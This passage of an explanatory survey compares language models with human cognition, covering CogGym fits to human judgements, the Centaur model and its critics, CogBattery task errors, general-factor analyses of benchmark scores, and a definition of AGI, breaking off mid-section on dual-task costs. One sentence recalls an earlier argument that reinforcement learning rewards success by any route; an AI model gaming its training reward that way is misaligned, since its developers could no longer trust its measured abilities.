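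These distances compare participants' own answers with each model's prediction of how a group of people would answer. Wu and colleagues asked for predictions because the models gave nearly the same answer each time an item was repeated. GPT-5.2's answers had 72 per cent of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro's had 38 per cent and Claude Opus's 10 per cent. The predictions measure how well a model can predict people's disagreements, which it may do even if its own answers barely vary. When the distance is computed from Gemini's own answers over ten runs, the median on text rises from 0.11 to 0.29, about as far from people as the uniform spread.

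A person asked the same question ten times would also tend to repeat the first answer, so the narrow spread of a model's answers is a poor reason to deny that the model resembles any individual. The narrow spread does count against using one model as a stand-in for a population, as some researchers and companies hope to do.

Larger models fit people better. Among open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the correlation between size and R² on text was 0.81. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, R² rose from 0.12 at 2 billion weights to 0.30 at 4 billion, 0.35 at 9 billion and 0.49 at 35 billion. Once the researchers allowed for size, newer open-weight models fitted no better than older ones on text or images, though they did slightly better on video. OpenAI's models didn't improve on text either, where GPT-4o scored 0.52 and the much later GPT-5.2 scored 0.51, but they rose from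 0.30 to 0.47 on images.

Over the same period, models came close to the maximum score on several tests of science, mathematics and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest that training favours these subjects because a program can check the answers, whereas it can't check a judgement of blame. This is consistent with the earlier argument that reinforcement learning rewards success by any route. It does not show that models can't improve both on these tests and at matching people's judgements, since developers have had little reason to train them for the latter.

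Individual mismatches between models and people are more informative than the averages. In one experiment, participants saw a few numbers from an unknown program and judged whether another number was likely to follow. After seeing 15, 39 and 35, 18 per cent of people thought 41 was likely, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run because all four numbers are odd. People seem to have considered both whether 41 was odd and how close it was to the other numbers, though only 11 people judged this item.

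In another experiment, a man who has bought a laptop tells a friend that it cost $51. On average, people assigned only about 19 per cent probability to a price of exactly $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $501 and $1,000. Gemini assigned 100 per cent to $51. A third item showed an object under a cloth. Of 29 people, 97 per cent recognised a bicycle, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, apparently because the cloth's outline looked like one. The researchers picked these cases because the mismatches were severe, so the results are weak evidence of how often such mismatches occur.

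Gemini's fit was lowest on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. It also tended to do badly on the same experiments as Claude Opus 4.7, so the cause seems to be something the models share, and switching providers would probably not help much.

### Other explanations for the low scores

A low R² could come from bad data or a faulty conversion. To test this, Wu and colleagues reran 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new participants. The new participants' averages had an R² of 0.84 with the original ones, while Gemini's had 0.62, so most of the gap reflects a real difference between Gemini and people. The new participants' R² was still below the ceilings of 0.92 to 0.95, perhaps because most of the new groups had only about 30 people, or because the web version changed some answers. Gemini's R² was about 74 per cent of theirs, and in three of the 15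 experiments Gemini predicted the original answers better than the new participants did.

Models might also differ from people because they are better at the tasks. Only 11 of the 258 experiments came with a measure of accuracy, and in these people averaged 79 per cent and Gemini 73 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 11 experiments this is weak evidence that the two are equally accurate. Gemini's answers fit people's best where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs, the opposite of what we would expect if better performance caused the mismatch. Most of the other experiments involve judgements with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so it is unclear what being better at them would mean. Even if models did perform better, that would only explain why their behaviour doesn't match people's, and the mismatch would remain.

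The opposite concern is contamination, where a model has seen a study in training and repeats its results. The researchers showed models the materials from 175 experiments and asked them to recall the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 correctly, or about 17 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 named five. The similarity between the recalled and real titles was not significantly related to how well the model fitted the human data. Title recall is a crude test, since a model could learn a study's findings without learning its title. But contamination would normally improve the fit, so it cannot easily explain the low scores.

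The effect of differences in the prompt is harder to rule out. CogGym required models, but not participants, to reply in a strict computer format and briefly explain each answer. It also excluded experiments in which later items depend on earlier answers. The newest models in the comparison date from April 2026, so the scores do not cover models released since.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

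Most developers train models to be useful. A model trained specifically to match people might match them much better. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built one called Centaur from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They transcribed 160 psychological experiments into a text dataset called Psych-101, which covers 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices. They trained Llama to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in that participant's session. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

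The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored its predictions of people's choices with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use in training. The average penalty was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with about 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model.

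Centaur also transferred to some new experiments. Psych-101 contains a game about spaceships that search planets for treasure, and Centaur predicted choices in a version about magic carpets better than competing models did. It also outperformed them on a gambling task with three options, although the closest tasks in training had two. On logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, its penalty was lower than Llama's (1.65 against 1.92).

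In these tests Centaur was given the participant's earlier choices, which makes prediction much easier. Someone who has pressed the left button twenty times will probably press it again, whatever the task. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play some games itself, using its own earlier choices as the history. In a two-option gambling task it scored 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as they did. This is better evidence than the prediction scores that Centaur behaves like people, but it comes from few tasks.

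Critics soon asked whether Centaur used the content of the experiments at all. In a preprint, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu suggested that it might rely on patterns in the sequence of choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2026, online December 2025), Liu and Ding changed the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. One version removed the instructions, another kept only the sequence of choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to always output J, one of the response keys.

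Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives this instruction as "Please choose option A", but the paper's wording concerns the letter J. The article also says that Centaur predicted human behaviour with up to 64 per cent accuracy across a series of experiments. That figure is for people's moves in one set of economic games. Centaur predicted an artificial agent's moves in those games with 35 per cent accuracy, and the people in the original study had also found the agent harder to predict.

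Centaur largely ignored an instruction to output J. With that instruction, or with no instructions, it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the sequence of choices, it outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand instructions and exploits superficial statistical cues. They also report that it did best on every task with the original prompt, so the rest of the text did affect its predictions.

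The instruction to output J is a weaker test of understanding than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the prompt still included the participant's record. If that record shows that the participant often pressed the other key, a good model should predict that they will disobey the instruction. Not outputting J could then reflect a correct inference about the participant as easily as a failure to understand the instruction.

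The test that gave Centaur only the sequence of choices is harder to dismiss. Centaur may have beaten the specialised models partly because Binz and colleagues gave each of them one group of settings for all participants, whereas Centaur can pick up an individual's habits from the record. Even so, the result shows that a model can get a lower prediction penalty without understanding the task.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut explanation on a wider range of tasks. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, and removed different parts of the prompt in 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

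retention = (ln k − penalty with the altered prompt) / (ln k − penalty with the full prompt)

Here k is the number of response options and ln k is the penalty for giving each option the same probability. Retention is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

Without the instructions, average retention was 0.84, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little. When the researchers also replaced what people saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", retention fell to −0.12. With only a minimal instruction and the sequence of choices, it was −0.26. These models depend on the content of the experiments, and the sequence of choices alone is not enough on average, though it may be on a few tasks.

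The size of the fall may exaggerate this dependence. A model that merely lacked information could still score 0 by guessing. The models scored below 0 because they made confident wrong predictions, so the strange wording probably disrupted them as well. The study did not alter the prompts for the original Centaur, but it did vary the order of earlier trials, and a simple shortcut would not easily explain the results. Shuffling the trials hardly changed the predictions in a task where the trials were independent, but did change them in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

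The same study gives another reason to be less impressed by Centaur's scores. A model with 0.6 billion weights could match a reproduction of the 70-billion-weight Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one. In CogGym, Wu and colleagues found an R² of 0.42 on text for Centaur, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary Llama had been trained to follow instructions, while Centaur was built on a version that had not. Still, training on human choices did not produce a model that answers like people across tasks.

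Other critics point to behaviour that no person would show. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. According to Science (2025), critics say that Centaur recalls too many digits and gives superhuman reaction times. Binz and colleagues had instead tested whether people were slower on choices about which Centaur was less certain, and found a close relation. A model can pass that test and still give absurd reaction times when asked for them directly.

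Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a move towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Oh and Gobet largely accept this and propose a more modest use for such models. If a model predicts choices that a psychological theory cannot, the theory has missed something, whatever happens inside the model. Binz and colleagues, for example, used Centaur's successes to help improve a simple theory of how people choose between products.

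The Centaur team had not replied to Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's results when the article appeared. In 2026, Binz and a larger group published *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. According to Oh and Gobet, the paper found this effect across model families, sizes and training objectives. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, so the models most people use may be less human-like than the models they were built from.

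### Same effect, different errors

Many earlier studies tested whether a model shows a well-known human effect. A model can show such an effect without matching human behaviour, though the two are easy to confuse. In the Stroop effect, for example, people are slower and less accurate at naming the ink colour of the word "red" when it is printed in green rather than red. A model that makes more mistakes on mismatched words than on matching ones shows the effect in the same direction, but it might make seven times as many extra mistakes as people do, or mistakes of another kind.

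*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in 54 open-weight models from 23 families. It adapted 13 standard psychological tasks to text and compared the models' results with published human data for each condition. The averages below weight all models equally.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary letters in the 2-back task | 7% | 33% |
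| Extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points |
| Accuracy lost by repeating digits backwards | 5 points | 42 points |
| Correct and incorrect answers told apart by stated confidence (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.57 |

In the 2-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter at a nearby but wrong distance. In the sequence G, V, V, the second V is a lure because it repeats the letter one place back. People and models both wrongly reported a match more often for lures than for other letters. That result alone could have been reported as a human-like memory error.

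The models, however, also said "match" to a third of the ordinary letters, about four and a half times as often as people did. Their rates of saying "match" to real matches and to lures differed by only 5 percentage points, compared with 37 for people. This looks more like a failure to do the task than like memory confused by recent letters. The letters stayed visible in the prompt throughout, so the models did not have to remember them.

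On the Stroop task, the models had to name a colour label and ignore a word that came with it. When the two conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 93 to 56 per cent, while people's fell from 98 to 93 per cent. The models gave the word instead 38 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. When asked to repeat digits, the models correctly repeated 75 per cent of nine-digit lists forwards, more than twice as many as people, but only 61 per cent of three-digit lists backwards, compared with 96 per cent for people.

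The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. On a set of general-knowledge questions, the models were right 66 per cent of the time but gave an average confidence of 86 per cent. People were right 72 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 79 per cent. The last row of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. By this measure, 47 of the 54 models did worse than people.

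Hou and colleagues also looked at the probability that a model had assigned to each option. For the 41 models where they could compare it well, this probability separated the correct answer from the incorrect one in 76 per cent of pairs, slightly better than people's stated confidence. The defect is therefore in how the models report confidence, and a researcher who used only their stated confidence would underestimate how well they can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

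A betting task shows how easily the form of a question can produce a false result. Models sorted strings of letters by an unstated grammar and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Thirty-seven of the 54 always made the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which was right 87 per cent of the time and always bet low. When the researchers labelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested almost always picked the same letter, whatever it stood for. Most of the constant betting therefore came from a preference for a label, so it is weak evidence that the models lacked insight into whether their answers were right.

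Nobody gave people the text versions of CogBattery's tasks, so some of the differences between people and models may come from adapting the tasks to text. The human Stroop task, for example, uses real colours and a time limit, and in the word-learning task the models could still see the list that people had to remember. Each model answered once, at a setting that removes randomness, so the study did not measure how much a model's answers vary. It also did not include closed models such as Claude and GPT-5 or test for contamination.

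The most serious limit is that 51 of the 54 models had to answer at once, without a chain of thought. In the 2-back task, only the three reasoning models separated real matches from lures better than people did. They were also the only ones of the 32 models performing above chance to reach a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent. A person who had to answer before thinking might look odd too. The 2-back false alarms are therefore evidence about models that cannot write out intermediate steps, whereas current assistants normally can.

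Larger models were closer to people on some measures but not others. The nine models with at least 27 billion weights showed a Stroop effect only 4 percentage points larger than people's, and their stated confidence separated right from wrong answers almost as well as people's did, though both estimates are uncertain. Their 2-back false-alarm rate was still 35 points higher than people's. On the go/no-go task, which asks people to press a button for one colour and hold back for another, the nine models differed from people by never pressing wrongly, while people did so on 21 per cent of the trials.

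On seven of CogBattery's 13 tasks, more than 70 per cent of the models were over one standard deviation from the human average, and larger models were not consistently closer to it. CogGym found a clear benefit from size, but the two results are compatible. CogGym mostly asks for judgements, and knowing more about what people think helps a model reproduce them. Many of CogBattery's tasks have a right answer, so a larger model can differ from people by making fewer mistakes than they do.

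### Errors that come from predicting text

Training is a plausible source of some mistakes that models make and people don't. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, argues that a system trained to produce text one token at a time (autoregression) should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

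A simple cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. To decode it, the solver moves each letter back, and the method is the same whether the message is sensible or nonsense. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence and only 13 per cent when it was a low-probability one. It also did better on familiar versions of a task, such as a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet because people use it to hide spoilers. Most other shifts are rare.

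These results come from a 2023 model that answered without extended reasoning. In 2024 the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, an early model trained with reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought. It did much better, especially on unusual variants such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. Reasoning reduced the effect of an answer's likelihood, but o1 was still more accurate when the answer was likely and wrote more intermediate text when it was unlikely. Stronger models have since replaced o1, so its scores don't indicate how often such errors occur now.

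People, too, are influenced by how likely a piece of text is. They misread an unexpected word as a common one, and anyone who decodes a message by hand starts to guess once a phrase looks familiar. To show that the errors of o1 or its successors are non-human, researchers would need to give people the same ciphers, with enough time and paper, and compare how often people and models make mistakes and which wrong words they write.

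## Whether models' abilities are organised as people's are

A model's mistakes on a single task give little evidence of how its abilities are related. If models' abilities are organised as people's are, test scores across a set of models should show both the positive manifold (positive correlations between scores on different tests) and the broad groups of abilities found in people.

### How researchers look for a general factor

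Researchers start with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They calculate the correlation between each pair of columns, then look for a small number of dimensions that account for all the correlations.

The simplest method is principal component analysis. It rescales every test to have a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. The weighted sum is the first component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue. Dividing the eigenvalue by the number of tests gives the component's share of all the variation in the table.

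Suppose that eight tests all correlate with one another at 0.82. No test stands out, so all eight get the same weight, 1/√8. The variance of the sum is then one eighth of the total of all the entries in the 8-by-8 correlation table, which consist of eight 1s and 56 entries of 0.82:

first eigenvalue = (8 + 56 × 0.82) / 8 = 1 + 7 × 0.82 = 6.74

The first component's share is 6.74 / 8, or about 84 per cent. The other seven have eigenvalues of 0.18 each and make up the remaining 16 per cent. With correlations of 0.4, the first component's share would be 48 per cent, which is typical of tests on people. With no correlation, it would still be 12.5 per cent.

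Small samples can produce a large first component by chance. Researchers check for this with Horn's parallel analysis, which shuffles each column separately to remove any relation between the tests, then recalculates the eigenvalues, and repeats this many times. They keep a component only if its real eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. Many studies instead use factor analysis, a related method that treats part of the variation on each test as specific to that test, due for example to odd wording, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with those from principal components.

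### One dimension dominates

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an early large study in 2024. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they began with 3,862 open models and removed near-duplicates until 591 were left. They assigned the benchmarks to broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme and tested whether the models' scores followed this grouping, but could not get an acceptable fit. The scores did fit a structure with a general factor and a smaller factor that merged reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The general factor's average loading was 0.81, which means it explained about 66 per cent of the variation in a typical test (the square of the loading). The results therefore reproduced the top level of the human hierarchy without most of the middle level.

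*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collects published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half the cells in its table are empty, because developers rarely run old models on new tests or new models on old ones. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare every pair. All 28 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 and averaging 0.82, the value in the example above. Nineteen models had scores on all five core tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. On these tests, the first component, which Krakauer calls G, explained 90 per cent of the variation, far more than is usual in people.

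The title refers to how this share changed over time. G explained 92 per cent of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77 per cent among seven released over the next six months. On a set of four tests, it explained 79 per cent among the earliest models and 64 per cent among those released after September 2024. Krakauer thinks G was strongest when every laboratory was building larger versions of the same design, and weakened as they began to specialise in areas such as programming and long chains of reasoning.

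The samples are too small to support this history. The 79 per cent figure comes from three models and the 64 per cent figure from four. Three models can differ along at most two dimensions, so the first component must explain at least half the variation in their scores, whatever the tests measure.

A narrower spread of scores could also explain the fall from 92 to 77 per cent. The average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two groups, which put the later models closer to the maximum. When scores bunch together, chance differences make up more of the variation, so correlations fall even if the abilities are as closely related as before. Height predicts success less well among professional basketball players than in the general population for much the same reason. When Krakauer added models in order of release without dropping the older ones, G's share on the four tests stayed above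 90 per cent.

He also subtracted G from the scores and examined the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off in which models gain one ability at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation follows from the subtraction itself. The five tests contribute almost equally to G, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero, and one can be high only if others are low. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

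The remainders for competition mathematics and graduate science correlated at 0.59, and those for school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. These pairs could be the beginnings of broad abilities like those found in people, but Horn's check did not support a second component in any of the seven analyses where Krakauer applied it.

### Cognitive tests outside the usual benchmarks

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed a much larger sample of 156 current models. A single factor explained 75 per cent of the variation in their scores on ten standard benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The researchers concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and built a benchmark called NeuroCognition from three tests that psychologists use to isolate particular abilities.

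In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the participant works out which figure completes a three-by-three grid. The spatial working memory test requires finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the participant must infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. The researchers ran these tests on only ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the factor analysis of 156 models did not include the tests.

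The models' average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect if they had a general factor. The picture version of Raven's was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. Among people, Raven's is the standard measure of fluid reasoning and one of the tests most closely related to the general factor. If the low correlation held up in a larger sample, it would therefore be a clear difference between how models' and people's abilities are organised. But the sample had only ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

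The models generally did better with text than with pictures, but people did not. On Raven's, nine people solved about 44 per cent of the text items, while an earlier group solved 81 per cent of the picture items. On the box search, where the maximum score is 1, eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, but several scored close to zero on the hard picture version.

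Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering the state of the search, while models have trouble manipulating information they already have. The conclusion about models is less certain. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no new information about the state and made the search itself no easier. GPT-5's main difficulty was therefore probably reading the picture.

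The researchers also compared which versions of the tests were relatively hard for each model and for people. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched one another. The other eight models either showed no match or tended to do relatively well where people struggled. A model can therefore have a high general score and still do relatively badly on different versions than people do.

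### What a general factor means in models

Models differ from one another for reasons that don't apply to people. A developer who spends more on training usually gets a model that is better at nearly everything, and later models tend to be better than earlier ones. Psychologists would face the same problem if they pooled children of different ages, since older children have larger vocabularies and also run faster. They avoid this by comparing children of the same age.

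Krakauer made a similar correction for release date. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date alone had explained between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation on each of the five core tests. The corrected scores still had an average correlation of 0.71, and G still explained 77 per cent of the variation, which matches the formula's result, (1 + 4 × 0.71) / 5 = 0.77. Models that score above the trend for their release date on one test usually do so on the others too.

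Kearns studied model size in a thesis on construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. If two benchmarks measure mathematical ability, their scores should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with scores on a history quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there is no evidence of a mathematical ability distinct from doing well on benchmarks in general.

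He used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, which ranged from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and the first component explained about 62 per cent of the variance. After he subtracted the score predicted from each model's number of weights, these figures fell to 0.48 and about 49 per cent. The first component's share of the variance depends on which models and tests a researcher includes, so the similarity between the 49 per cent and the human figure means little.

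Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared, and size accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models on that factor. When he added size to the statistical model and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for levelling off near the maximum, three large factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

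His own results suggest that most of this came from the rescaling. When he kept the rescaling but left out size, he got nearly the same split, 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Finding three factors also doesn't rule out a general one, because his model allows the three to correlate and all of them rise with size. In people, psychologists infer the general factor partly from the correlations between broad abilities.

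Kearns found that a model's scores on other tasks predicted its performance on a new task much better than its size did, which also suggests that the tasks have more in common than a dependence on size. For each task in turn, he used the lower 80 per cent of scores to predict the top 20 per cent. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. The error fell to 1.47 with five principal components from the other tasks and to 1.16 with his own predictive model, though the difference between these last two was not statistically significant.

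A collection of models also differs from a population of people, and this is harder to correct for. A psychologist who tests a few thousand people can generalise to millions of others from the same population. Kearns doubts that models form such a population, because developers may release only those that do well in internal tests and because the collection changes so quickly. The leaderboard he used lists 4,576 models but only 64 architectures, and many entries are modified copies of others. Counting them as independent cases makes the results look more certain than they are, as it would if thousands of people tested came from a few dozen families.

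Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping internet text and that laboratories optimise them for known benchmarks. Many benchmarks also consist of short written questions about mathematics, science or general knowledge, so some of the correlation between scores may come from the shared subject or format.

In people, general factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, according to Krakauer, so it hardly matters which tests a psychologist chooses. The choice seems to matter more for models. Programming had a weight of 0.45 in his five-test version of G, about the same as the other tests. When he added a harder test of knowledge, programming's weight fell to 0.20, although the number of models with complete scores also fell, from 19 to 9.

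These studies support a match between the structure of models' abilities and people's only at the most general level. Models' scores rise and fall together even after researchers control for release date or size, but studies have not consistently found the broad groups of abilities seen in people. In CogBattery, too, psychologists' groupings of human tasks did not predict models' scores. Engineers could investigate the cause more directly than psychologists can, by training two otherwise identical models, one without any mathematical text, and seeing which other abilities were weaker in that model.

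### Scoring one model against an educated adult

Models can show a strong general factor and still have very uneven abilities. Suppose that three models score 80, 90 and 100 on mathematics and 10, 11 and 12 on mazes. The two tests correlate perfectly, yet every model is far better at mathematics. If every model scored zero on mazes, that test would drop out of the analysis because its scores would not vary. Researchers have to compare models with people on each ability separately to find such gaps.

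*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as an educated adult's. It adapts ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme and gives each a maximum of 10 points, so a total score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
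| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a new pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Update a list of numbers, or recall a set of images | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
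| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a colour quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call GPT-5's profile of abilities "jagged". It got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. Its scores also varied within a single ability. In working memory, it got both points for text but only one of four for images. In retrieval, it got four of six points for producing ideas fluently but none of the four for avoiding invented facts.

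Mathematics and reasoning contributed 13 points of the 30-point rise from 27 to 57, and vision and hearing contributed 10. The version of GPT-4 in the comparison could not process images or sound, so some of the rise comes from giving a model new kinds of input. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the table illustrates the method better than it shows current abilities.

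The scores also depend on who awards them. The framework describes tasks in words and lets people use the best tests available, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on a fixed set of questions but also means that two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no credit for adapting to unstated rules, a skill the framework illustrates with the Wisconsin card test. Haznitrama and colleagues found that the ten models they tested, including GPT-5, did best on that test, and that several reached the human range. Different test conditions may explain part of the discrepancy. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its automatic mode, while Haznitrama and colleagues gave models their full record of moves and encouraged them to reason step by step.

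### Objections to a human scale

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can hide a serious weakness, because high scores make up for low ones. A model with 90 points and no ability to store memories would be like a brilliant person with amnesia. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which a sum does not reflect. If the total were the lowest of the ten scores, both GPT-4 and GPT-5 would get 0. Hendrycks and colleagues defend equal weights as a way to reward breadth, accept that other weights could be reasonable, and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

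It is also unclear how an actual educated adult would score. One sample question asks for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, which many graduates could not give. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested areas, which takes more than a college degree. The 43 points that GPT-5 lacked therefore do not measure its distance from a typical graduate. Testing a few hundred adults would allow that comparison.

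Researchers disagree about whether a model should get credit for help from its harness. Developers use long context windows to compensate for models' lack of lasting memory, and search tools to compensate for their unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the missing ability and break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Krakauer replies that people also think with tools, and that testing a tool-using model without them is like testing a literate person who is not allowed to write.

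Both views are right, but for different aims. If the aim is performance parity, a model that reliably retrieves yesterday's conversation from a file has done what the task requires, and researchers can test whether the file still works after a month. A structural match is a claim about the model's own abilities, so retrieving information from a file should not count as having a good memory.

Kearns objects to applying a human scheme of abilities to machines because he thinks this distorts the scheme. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll groups summarise which abilities vary together among people. As with the bar examination, a model's score on one ability in a group may be a poor guide to its scores on the others. GPT-5's working-memory scores for text and images are an example. Factor analysis can also overlook abilities that nearly all people share, because it uses only differences between people.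 For example, almost any healthy adult can remember having had a conversation the day before, but a model may not.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, notes that because the ten areas come from psychological theory that predates the models, nobody can quietly drop those on which a favoured system does badly. It distinguishes the areas from the tests and weights, which researchers chose later for AI. The definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a model to perform well when prompted, and a model that covers all ten areas may still cope badly with unfamiliar conditions.

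Hendrycks and colleagues can accept much of Kearns's criticism, because they set out to define human-level ability, for which people are the natural standard. Their list can be used to check whether a model performs as well as people do, even if its abilities are organised differently. It is less suitable for detecting an alien intelligence. The score for each ability is capped at 10 points, so a model that solves problems no mathematician has solved gets the same mark for mathematics as one that matches a highly proficient adult, and an ability that no person has would add no points.

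## Doing several things at once

Separate scores for each ability do not show how well a model performs when it has to use several together. People do worse when they do two tasks at once. Whether models do too depends on what "at once" means, because writers use "multitasking" for four different things.

In its loosest sense, "multitasking" means versatility. One model can translate a letter for one user and debug a program for another, but a bilingual programmer can do both too, and we wouldn't call that multitasking. A model can also switch tasks within a conversation, as when a user asks for help with a budget and then sends a photograph of a rash. It can do two tasks in one prompt, such as solving a problem while counting how often a word appears. A developer can also run many copies of a model in parallel, each with its own task.

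When a model switches between tasks or handles two at once, its situation resembles those in which psychologists study human multitasking, so comparing it with people makes sense. Running parallel copies of a model has no counterpart in a single person. A team also works in parallel, but its members are different people who learned their jobs separately.

### Two tasks in one prompt

Psychologists often measure the dual-task cost in milliseconds. A model's speed depends on its hardware and on how much text it writes, so it is more useful to measure the accuracy lost, as a share of the score on the task alone:

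dual-task cost = (score alone − score with a second task) / score alone

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) provide the data for this calculation in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*. They gave five small open-weight models three kinds of problem. The maths problems were short word problems, such as working out how many tarts Julia has after giving some away. In the chain problems, one substance turned into another over several steps, and the model had to identify the first substance. In the analogies, the model had to work out a rule for altering two-letter codes. Each problem appeared among several others of the same kind, which the model had to ignore.

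In some prompts, the researchers gave the model a second task, which was to remember three words, count how often "the" appeared, or multiply 34 by 26 without showing its working. The main problem stayed the same, so any change in accuracy should come from the second task. When the model also had to count words, the average maths score fell from 88.3 per cent to 82.2 per cent, a relative drop of about 7 per cent.

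| Main task | Score alone | Cost of remembering words | Cost of counting words | Cost of multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 88.3% | none | 7% | 4% |
| Chains | 97.2% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 14% | 9% | 14% |

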